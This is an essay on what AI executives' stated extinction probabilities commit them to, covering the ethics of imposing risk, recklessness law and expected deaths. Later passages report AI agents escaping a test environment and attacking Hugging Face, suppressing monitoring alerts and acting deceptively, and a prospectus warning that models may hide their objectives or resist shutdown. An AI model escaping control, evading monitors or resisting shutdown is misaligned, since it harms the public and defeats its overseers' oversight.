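# What stated extinction probabilities commit AI executives to doing

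## What have AI executives said about the chance of catastrophe?

Several people who run artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said publicly that the technology they are building could end in catastrophe, and a few have put a percentage on it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has given figures between 10 and 25 percent. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has gone as high as 20 percent. Both companies are still developing AI. Most people would refuse to board a plane with those odds of crashing. Axios' 2025 column *Behind the Curtain* asks the harder question of whether you would build such a plane and let other people board it, which is the position AI executives are in.

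Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google (whose AI research arm is Google DeepMind) are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Leaders of all four have warned of disaster in some form. Amodei and Musk gave numerical estimates, while their counterparts at OpenAI and Google mostly did not.

The slang for such a number is p(doom), short for "probability of doom". It is a credence, a probability that expresses how strongly a person believes something. A weather forecaster's 10 percent chance of rain is based on thousands of earlier days much like today. No comparable record exists for machines more capable than people, so a p(doom) is a judgement with no measured frequency behind it. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, puts his own figure at 10 to 20 percent, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes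 him telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a figure of 10 percent can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the actual danger, though still a fair guide to what the speaker believes, provided one knows what the speaker was talking about, which is often unclear.

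### The record

The closest AI executives have come to a common position is the Statement on AI Risk, which gives no probability of catastrophe. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed this short text from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, in May 2023. It ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics as a global priority. Gendron (2023) reported on the statement for Business Insider in *AI poses 'extinction' risk comparable to nuclear war*.

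Amodei gave his first widely reported figure two months later, at a Fortune conference in July 2023. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that he sorted the dangers by time frame. In the short term he worried about bias and misinformation, in the medium term about people doing serious harm with models that are good at science, and in the long term about systems that act by themselves and are hard to stop. He put existential risk at the extreme end of the long term. When the interviewer then asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist, he guessed that things would go really well, but added that there was a 10 or 20 percent risk that "this" would go wrong. He did not say which of these dangers "this" covered.

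Later in 2023 Amodei widened the range to 10 to 25 percent, and journalists have repeated it ever since, usually without quoting the sentence it came from. In September 2025 an interviewer at an Axios event in Washington asked him for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he said he hated the term but gave a 25 percent chance of things going very badly and a 75 percent chance of them going very well.

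In 2026 Amodei changed how he spoke about the risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called it "deeply unclear" whether human institutions are mature enough for the power AI will bring (Amodei, 2026). He also attacked "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious style of thinking about risk. In September CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him how likely AI was to kill people. Amodei replied that bare percentages were an easy way of talking that he had used in the past, and that the chance was "not all that high" (NDTV, *Can AI Kill Humans?*). He preferred to speak of two paths, with a very low risk on the right one and a higher risk on the wrong one. It is hard to tell whether this lowers his earlier estimate of 25 percent. He did not withdraw his old figures, and he mentioned 10 percent in his answer as an example of the kind of talk he was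 giving up.

The public has mostly learned Musk's estimate of the chance of catastrophe second-hand. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, writes that it has hovered between 10 and 20 percent. Musk's attitude to the risk is better documented. In July 2025, after xAI released its Grok 4 model, he said that AI would most likely turn out well and that, if it did not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

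Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, discussed the risk on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025 but gave no figure. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that the public is right to be concerned, and he disagreed with people in the industry who call the dangers overblown. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026), which reported his remarks, includes no percentage either. His colleague Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief AI readiness officer, declined to give one. *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) reports that she called such estimates "just guessing" and the risk "not zero".

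Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has refused more than once to give a number. In July 2026 a reporter stopped him on Capitol Hill and asked for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. He would not give even a range, and said that anyone who could put an exact figure on doomsday must be better at statistics than he is, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Six weeks later Fortune asked him about a 10 percent chance of extinction by the end of the decade. He replied that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, but that companies and governments should treat a risk of that size as intolerable, "whether it's 10 or eight or six", as quoted in Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk "unacceptable"* (2026). He also said that OpenAI had not taken a 10 percent risk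 and would not, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* (Astra is OpenAI's flagship model). That claim is hard to reconcile with his refusals, because saying that OpenAI has stayed below 10 percent requires some estimate of the risk, if only an upper bound.

The table sets the main statements side by side. Quotation marks enclose the speaker's own words, and the remaining entries are reporters' paraphrases.

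| Speaker and role | Date | Words or figure | Outcome named | Time span | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong" | None | Oreskovic |
| Dario Amodei | Later in 2023 | 10 to 25 percent | Varies with the reporter | None | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | "a 25% chance" | "things go really, really badly" | None | Axios |
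| Dario Amodei | September 2026 | "some chance", "not all that high" | "things will go wrong" | None | NDTV |
| Elon Musk, xAI | By 2025 | Up to 20 percent | AI destroys the world | None | Axios |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 2025 | "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | p(doom), undefined | None | Axios |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2026 | "little margin for error"; no figure | A "species-level transition" | The next decade | The Stanford Daily |
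| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2026 | "very low"; no figure | AI wipes out humanity | None | TMZ |
| Sam Altman | September 2026 | "we are not taking any of those numbers of risk" is how "we need to act" | Human extinction | End of the decade, from the question | Prothom Alo |

### Extinction or catastrophe

Extinction means the death of all or nearly all humans. Catastrophe also includes disasters that most people survive, such as a collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control over society to machines. Speakers and the reporters who cover them use "doom" for either. One Axios article defines p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) destroys humanity, and another defines it as a best guess at the probability of an "existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario". One of these articles presents Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent as the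 chance that AI "wipes away our species", while the other presents it as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, which is a much weaker claim.

The 25 percent figure Amodei gave in September 2025 is the one people quote most, and it probably covers more than extinction. The interviewer asked about doom, but Amodei objected to the term and then gave his figure for things going "really, really badly". Journalists added their own interpretations of what that meant. The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* links the figure to job losses and security risks. Both subjects came up in the interview, where Amodei warned that white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interprets the figure as covering threats to whole societal systems, existential risks, badly misused AI and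 runaway outcomes.

Amodei's two figures, 25 percent for a bad outcome and 75 percent for things going "really, really well", add up to 100 percent and leave no room for a mediocre future. Either he gives no weight to a middling result, which would be odd, or the 25 percent covers everything that falls well short of "really, really well". He was speaking off the cuff on a stage and may have meant neither. On any of these readings, his credence in extinction itself is at most 25 percent and may be a good deal lower. He has not said how much lower, so a reader who treats the whole 25 percent as the chance that everyone dies is assuming something he did not say.

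### What the figure averages over

A credence of this sort already allows for the efforts people will make to prevent the disaster. Suppose that the world takes the right path with probability *q*, that the chance of catastrophe on that path is *a*, and that the chance on the wrong path is *b*. The overall figure is then

p = q × a + (1 − q) × b.

Very different beliefs can produce the same estimate. In an invented example, someone who thinks the two paths equally likely, with a risk of 5 percent on one and 45 percent on the other, arrives at 25 percent. So does someone who is 75 percent sure that the right path will be taken, and who puts the risk at 1 percent on that path and 97 percent on the wrong one. The second person thinks taking the right path would remove nearly all the danger, while the first thinks real danger would remain even then.

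In the CNN interview, Amodei called his earlier figures "unconditional probabilities", the technical name for averages of this kind. His complaint that a bare 10 percent sounds like "a roll of the dice" is therefore fair, since policy does not affect how a die lands. But if 25 percent was his honest average in 2025, it already included his hopes for regulation, better safety research and Anthropic's own good behaviour, so those hopes are not a reason to lower it further. He also described risk in both directions at the fork, telling Cooper that going too slowly would put the wrong people in charge of the technology and so raise the risk again.

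Pichai said that he was optimistic about p(doom) but that the underlying risk was high. He explained that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. The underlying risk is roughly what he would expect if nobody responded, and his optimism is about the risk that remains after people do. His statement depends more than any other in the table on what other people do in the future.

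Most of the speakers also leave out a time span, which makes their figures hard to compare. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over a decade is about 1 percent a year. Spread over thirty years, the period Basir attaches to Hinton's lower figure, it is about a third of 1 percent a year. A steady yearly risk that comes to 10 percent after ten years comes to about 27 percent after thirty. The real risk would probably not be steady, since most of the people who worry expect it to be concentrated around the arrival of systems that surpass human abilities. Even so, Amodei's 25 percent with no date and somebody else's 10 percent by 2036 could reflect the same view of the risk.

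### Inside the companies

The most precise statement on record, giving an outcome, a period and a lower bound, comes from Evan Hubinger, who ranks below Anthropic's top executives. He leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend). In September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, Hubinger posted that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports the post, including his admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Hubinger's estimate may well be more pessimistic than Amodei's 25 percent, because it covers only human extinction and only the next ten years.

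Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in support the same week, in a personal capacity. He gave no probability, but he wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour, and that companies keep building them because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

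Hubinger and Marks both work on safety, and people who choose that work are likely to be more worried than other engineers. Marks's remark about seniority is one insider's impression, not a count. But people from more than one company hold this view. Paul Christiano, once head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee that same week. Axios quotes him as expecting that humans will "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if anyone builds it without more robust alignment, in which case "most people could die". He did not say how likely anyone is to build it that way. A few days later, a former Google DeepMind employee warned that AI could kill all humans and that time to avoid this could be running out, as reported in CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026).

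Anthropic worded the risk differently for investors in its share prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells stock to the public. The prospectus came out on 26 October 2026, about seven weeks after Hubinger's post. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern that exists even "within our organization". Anthropic told investors that increasingly autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention, and that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline" as the models get better at concealing their objectives. *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (CBS News) reports similar warnings, including that models might "resist shutdown". The company also conceded that the entire insurance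 industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

The prospectus passages that Nolan and CBS News quote contain no percentage. They use "could" and "may", and an investor who reads that a technology "could pose" existential risks cannot tell whether the company means one chance in four or one in a million. Lists of risk factors are ordinarily worded this way, so the wording is not evidence of a retreat from Amodei's figures. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida specialist in share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, though it is unusual for the end of humanity to be among them. Still, the prospectus is a formal statement by the company, whereas the percentages are remarks by individuals, and the company has committed itself to much less than its chief executive has.

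### Outside opinion

People outside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI disagree far more widely than the heads of those companies do. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and a long-standing sceptic, says that any figure is a wild guess and that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Axios reports both views, along with the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that present systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. That finding counts against panic over current chatbots, but p(doom) concerns their successors, so it is little evidence about Hubinger's decade.

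In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety because he did not know how worried he should be, and because the stakes were so high that he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the matter. Until recently, he had worried more about climate change. He also specifies that by "x-risk" he means only extinction by AI, and few of the executives have been that specific.

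Surveys give steadier estimates than individuals do, but not firm ones. AI Impacts, a research group, polled machine-learning researchers in 2022, and the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer rose to 10 percent, according to Nolan. Those answers are four years old and predate the systems that alarmed Hubinger and Marks. The increase is also odd, because losing control is only one of the ways advances in AI could end in disaster, so the narrower question should have drawn the lower number. The change of wording apparently doubled the estimate, and the top of Musk's range is likewise double the bottom.

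## When does a stated probability oblige the speaker to act?

Stating a probability does not by itself commit anyone to act. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey did not take on a duty by giving their estimates. Hinton's estimate is close to Amodei's, but it puts less pressure on him to act because he does not run a company that builds the systems he is worried about.

Getting from a number to a duty takes further premises, and they are easiest to see in a case where hardly anyone would dispute them. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks his passenger, who has two close relatives in the car, whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of a crash that kills everyone on board. The driver plainly ought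 to wait. Häggström compares him with Sam Altman deciding whether to release a new model, and the reasoning behind the comparison can be set out in four premises:

1. The speaker sincerely believes that the chance of catastrophe is high.
2. The speaker's own work adds to that chance.
3. The gains from the work do not justify imposing the added risk on other people.
4. The speaker has a better course open.

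Therefore the speaker must take that course.

All four hold for the taxi driver, and removing any one changes the verdict. If a passenger were bleeding to death, saving five minutes might be worth a 1 percent risk. If a lorry with failed brakes were bearing down on the taxi, waiting might be no safer than jumping.

An executive's stated probability supports only the premise about belief. Amodei's 25 percent covers the whole world, including what rivals and governments do. His own company's contribution is the marginal risk, which is the chance of catastrophe if the company keeps building minus the chance if it stops. With a world figure of 25 percent, the marginal risk could be ten percentage points, zero, or even negative if the company makes the whole field safer. Executives also dispute that they have a better course, usually by saying that others would build the systems anyway. The argument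 also doesn't conclude that an executive must resign. The taxi driver only has to wait for the bridge, and an executive's better course might likewise be to slow down or support regulation.

### Wide scope and narrow scope

"You say 20 percent, so you must quit" therefore skips most of the argument. It also contains a subtler mistake, which a distinction drawn by the philosopher John Broome brings out. Most people accept that it is irrational to believe you ought to do something and yet not intend to do it. There are two ways to state the requirement behind this:

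- Narrow scope: if you believe you ought to do X, then rationality requires you to intend to do X.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if you believe you ought to do X, you intend to do X.

The two sentences differ in what the requirement covers. On the narrow reading, the belief alone, however foolish, creates a requirement to act. A man who has persuaded himself that he ought to burn down his neighbour's barn would be rationally required to plan the fire. On the wide reading, which Broome defends, the requirement applies to the combination of belief and intention. The man is irrational if he keeps the belief without the intention, and he can fix this by giving up the belief.

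An executive is inconsistent if he believes that his work creates a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, holds that nobody may impose such a risk for the gains on offer, and carries on although he could stop. He could become consistent by stopping, by deciding that the gains are worth more than he had thought, or by revising his 20 percent estimate. The inconsistency alone gives him no reason to choose stopping over the other two.

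That makes consistency sound easier than it is. Withdrawing a number in public does not help if the speaker still believes it, because the conflict is between what he believes and what he does. He also cannot lower his estimate just because it has become awkward. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher critical of the wide reading, has made a similar argument that nobody can sensibly reason from "I do not intend to do this" to "so I have no duty to do it". Beliefs have to follow evidence, so an honest speaker would lower his estimate because of something he had learned, such as a new method for keeping AI systems under control. Amodei's complaint to CNN about bare percentages is a good reason to speak differently about the risk, but not a reason to think it is smaller.

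The charge of inconsistency still has some force, because the speaker has to answer it by saying which premise he rejects. If he thinks the gains justify a one-in-five risk to everyone, critics can ask what those gains are, and if he thinks his company adds no risk, they can ask what would happen without it. He also cannot consistently cite 20 percent to show how seriously he takes safety and then treat the danger as remote when a legislature proposes a liability law.

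The recent statements of Amodei and Altman are not enough to show that either man is inconsistent. Amodei gave a high probability without saying what level of risk would be too much to impose, and Altman named intolerable levels of risk without giving a probability. If Altman came to believe that OpenAI's work carried a 6 percent risk of extinction, the lowest level he ruled out, he would have to change course or abandon his own standard.

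An executive's duty to act may not depend on his beliefs. If a company's work does in fact impose an unjustifiable risk and a better course is available, its chief executive ought to take that course even if he has never thought about it. The main effect of stating a probability is that he can no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

### Is the number only shorthand?

One reply is that a figure like 10 percent just means that nobody knows. If so, the speaker does not assign extinction a high probability, and the argument fails at its first step. We can test this by asking whether he would have been equally happy to say one in a million. If he would, "10 percent" misled everyone who heard it, and he ought to correct it. Otherwise, he believes the risk is far above one in a million, which may be enough for the argument to succeed.

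The argument does not need a precise probability, only one that is above the highest risk anyone may impose. Häggström discusses the "Faust parameter", Scott Aaronson's 2023 term for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2 percent. Anyone who shares that limit need not decide between 10 and 25 percent, since even 3 percent would be too high. Vagueness about the outcome is a bigger problem. Aaronson's limit is for extinction, but Amodei's 25 percent probably covers milder disasters too, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

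Deep uncertainty about a risk is a reason to wait if research can reduce that uncertainty. For a single choice that has to be made now, it may make no difference. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a system carries no risk and that it carries a 20 percent risk. The average is 10 percent, and on a plain expected-value calculation the developer should treat the system like one with a known risk of 10 percent. Now suppose the developer could find out which it is through a year of research. The developer could wait and then build only if the system turned out to be safe. This removes the risk entirely, but means a year's delay and an even chance of having to give the system up. With a known 10 percent risk, waiting would not help, because the risk would still be 10 percent at the end of the year. The reason to wait is weaker if the research is unlikely to settle the question, or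 if delay has dangers of its own, as Amodei believes.

Häggström thinks the lack of reliable probabilities makes Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the taxi driver's. He puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly before release that the risk is small. He argues that they have not done so and that their present safety tests cannot do it, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do. Testers can therefore trust the results only if they already know that the model is not deceiving them. A developer could object that a burden of proof nobody can meet amounts to a ban, and that critics should defend it openly as one, but the developer would then be conceding that nobody has shown the risk to be small.

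The Manhattan Project is a precedent for going ahead in this state of knowledge. Häggström recounts that its physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found it very unlikely, but they closed their report by calling further work "highly desirable". By then, the first test had already taken place, in July 1945. The physicists did at least produce a calculation that others could check, while few of the executives' percentages come with anything similar.

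A speaker who gives a number, even a rough one, should tell listeners what they need to use it: the outcome it covers, the period, what it assumes about other people's efforts, and what evidence would change it. Hubinger gave the outcome and the period with his estimate. It also matters whether the figure is for one product or for the whole enterprise. Häggström warns that the risk would soon add up if a 2 percent limit applied separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be slightly less than half. His paper is dated 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5. No catastrophe followed, but that is weak evidence that the release was safe, since a release with a 1 percent risk would cause no catastrophe 99 times in 100.

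### Hypocrisy and the truth of the warning

An executive who warns that AI could cause extinction but keeps building it may be a hypocrite, but that would not make the warning false. A doctor who smokes while telling patients to quit is still right that smoking causes cancer.

AI executives' conduct is only weak evidence of whether they believe their own warnings, because an executive may believe the warning and also believe that stopping would not help. If a man says that a bridge has a one-in-four chance of collapsing and drives his children across it every morning, the natural conclusion is that he does not believe what he says. A sceptic could say the same of AI executives and dismiss their warnings as marketing. If the sceptic is right, the four-premise argument no longer applies to them, because the premise about sincere belief is false, but they are guilty of frightening the public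 with a danger they do not believe in.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* favours this more charitable reading and calls the situation "not hypocrisy but a trap". According to the article, everyone involved seems to think the risk is real, but nobody thinks they can stop alone, because stopping would give the lead to whoever worries least. Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and left the industry, writing that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly". He claimed that their safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, not that it was fake. Hubinger, also at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger, but he stayed at the company.

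The two men seem to agree about the danger, so their probabilities probably don't explain why they acted differently. They seem to disagree about whether fear of a faster rival is a good enough reason to continue. Two cases are weak evidence for what "everyone" in the industry believes, and a competitive trap explains why people stay without showing that they are right to. Still, the contrast illustrates how little the premise about belief settles on its own.

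### Recklessness in law

The Model Penal Code, a template for US state criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The disregard must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. The Code makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt.

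A stated probability is evidence that the speaker took the risk consciously, because someone who has told an audience that there is a 25 percent chance of disaster cannot easily plead ignorance. It also suggests that the risk was substantial in the speaker's own estimation, though a court would want to know how much of it came from the defendant's conduct. It does not settle whether the risk was unjustifiable. A surgeon who operates knowing that one patient in four will die is not reckless if the patient would certainly die without the operation. AI executives who point to the benefits of their work make a similar defence. Their critics can reply that the surgeon's patient agreed to the operation, while the public has not agreed to the risk from AI.

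Two states have already used the knowledge of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, against them in civil suits, though over harms far smaller than extinction. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". To show that he knew of the danger, it quotes a 2015 interview in which he said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Taken literally, this puts the chance above one half, which is higher than any figure the executives have given since and hard to reconcile with the "very low" he offered in July 2026. It may well have been a quip. It also fits Florida's case poorly, because the case is largely about ChatGPT encouraging suicides, helping mass shooters and making children dependent on it, and someone can expect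 superintelligence to end the world without knowing that a chatbot will harm a teenager. Florida has better evidence in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes.

### The California lawsuit

California's suit of 16 November 2026 is closer to the subject of the executives' warnings, because it concerns loss of control over AI systems. In July, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, California's suit is the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, brings civil claims for unfair competition and public nuisance, and does not have to prove recklessness as the Model Penal Code defines it.

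Knowledge is central to California Attorney General Bonta's case against OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company endangered the public by "knowingly developing advanced AI models" without adequate safeguards, and that it tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. It says OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and was "well aware" that its models behave unpredictably and can take destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task. Yet during experiments, according to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately left out protections that it builds into its public products. The complaint also quotes current and former employees who see a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

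Bonta also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes these as incidents the company reported itself, not as 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Much of the case may depend on what OpenAI knew and when. Bonta says in the complaint that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. If it ignored them, it was running a risk it knew about, but if it missed them, it may only have been careless. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control when Hugging Face told it, days later. In its nuisance claim, California also argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, which is much the same question as whether a risk is "unjustifiable" under the Model Penal Code.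 Bonta will have to win that argument even if he proves everything he alleges about what OpenAI knew.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri says in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company takes misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) seriously. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he gives more detail, listing published technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot".

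This reply mostly addresses fairness and what OpenAI did after July, and it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI knew about the problem earlier. If every major laboratory had identified the problem, OpenAI presumably had too, which helps Bonta. But it may also help OpenAI, because a company that behaves like the rest of its industry is harder to portray as unusually careless. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

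Bonta also relies on OpenAI's own disclosures. The Associated Press reports that he cites the company's October announcement that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report in which it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that publishes bad news about its models therefore gives its opponents evidence, and so does an executive who states a probability. The safest legal advice may be to say nothing, which would leave the public knowing less about the risk. But an executive who carefully avoids estimating the chance of catastrophe could still be at fault, because under the Model Penal Code a person can be negligent for failing to notice a risk he should have been aware of.

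## How many expected deaths do the numbers imply, and what risks may other industries impose?

Whether a risk is justifiable depends partly on how much harm it could cause. A common measure for risks to life is expected deaths, the number of people a disaster would kill multiplied by the chance that it happens. A 1 percent chance of an accident that kills 200 people comes to two expected deaths. This figure is an average over many imagined repetitions, since in the real case either 200 people die or nobody does.

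Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, puts the world population on 1 July 2026 at 8.3 billion. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month. The difference changes the expected number of deaths by about 1 percent, far less than the uncertainty in the probabilities does.

Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent seems to cover a wider class of disasters than extinction, so it probably isn't his estimate of the chance that everyone dies. If it were, the expected deaths in a population of 8.3 billion would be between 830 million and about 2.1 billion. The table repeats this calculation, allowing for the wider meaning and for the possibility that he is wrong. It counts no deaths from catastrophes short of extinction, which favors the executives.

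| Reading of "10 to 25 percent" | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All of it is extinction | 10 to 25% | 830 million to 2.1 billion |
| A quarter of it is extinction | 2.5 to 6.25% | 208 to 519 million |
| All extinction, but ten times too high | 1 to 2.5% | 83 to 208 million |
| All extinction, but a hundred times too high | 0.1 to 0.25% | 8.3 to 21 million |
| A hundred times too high, and a quarter of it extinction | 0.025 to 0.0625% | 2.1 to 5.2 million |

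Even if the stated probabilities are a hundred times too high, they imply at least 8.3 million expected deaths, roughly the population of New York City. Some sceptics would reduce the probabilities much further. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. The fourth row applies to a reader who is 99 percent sure that Newport is right and that this would remove the danger, but who would otherwise believe Amodei. To get below a thousand expected deaths, that reader would have to put the chance that Newport is wrong at about one in a million.

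Outsiders can apply these discounts, but an executive who gives a figure of 25 percent and believes it has to calculate the expected deaths from that figure or explain how much of it refers to outcomes other than extinction.

### Pascal's mugging

Calculations like these make many philosophers uneasy, because a large enough loss can dominate the result even if it is very unlikely. The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a fantastic reward. You are almost certain he is lying, but however small a chance you give him of telling the truth, he can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Decision theorists disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong.

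Häggström asks whether a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would be acceptable for a single new model. With a world population of 8 billion, that comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He thinks the figure deserves serious weight, but he doesn't conclude from the multiplication alone that the release is forbidden. He is even more wary of calculations that include people who might live in the distant future. Some estimates of how many people could exist if humanity spread through space are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction yields trillions of expected deaths. Anyone who took such calculations literally could never cross a street. Häggström reckons that doing so has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of starting a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start a world war in 1914.

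A 10 percent chance raises none of these difficulties. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers has a 17 percent chance of firing, well inside Amodei's range, and nobody needs a theory about vast stakes to refuse to fire it at a stranger. One proposed solution to Pascal's mugging is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but a threshold high enough to exclude 10 percent would also mean ignoring the risk of firing a revolver with one bullet in ten chambers. People insure against probabilities as low as the 0.1 percent in the table's fourth row. The Pascal worry could apply again if one company's own share of the risk were tiny, but that would be no reason to set aside the figure for the whole world.

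### What the total leaves out

An expected-deaths figure counts only people who are alive when the disaster happens, but extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If they are counted, even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to 10 billion expected deaths. Critics object to counting hypothetical people. Häggström has some sympathy for counting them but now considers it an impractical detour, because the danger to people now living is reason enough to act.

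The sum also leaves out losses that kill nobody. If machines permanently took control of society but kept everyone alive, the table would show no deaths, though most people would call that a catastrophe. The total also depends on when extinction happens. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, when a 25 percent risk of extinction would mean about 2.6 billion expected deaths. Finally, the sum doesn't count any lives that AI might save.

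The number of expected deaths measures how much is at stake. An asteroid with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would also carry 830 million expected deaths, though nobody would be at fault. A company's blame depends on how much of the risk it adds and what else it could have done.

### Reactors, aircraft and chemical plants

Official safety targets for aircraft and nuclear reactors are far stricter than 10 percent, but they use different units, so comparing them with a p(doom) requires converting them first.

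The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims to keep the chance of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down, to no more than one in 10,000 per reactor per year. Core damage need not hurt anybody outside the plant if the containment building holds. The objective for a large early release of radioactivity, which could kill people nearby, is one in 100,000 a year, according to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body. EPRI also reports that recent studies found a wide margin between this objective and the NRC's underlying health goals, so a plant that only just met the objective would expose its neighbours to considerably less danger than those goals allow.

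The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, says that catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable". *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an extremely improbable failure as one that nobody expects to happen during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of a given type. Engineers usually translate this as a chance of one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that faulty systems had caused about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and the new objective was fewer than one. Assuming that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each condition is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion per hour.

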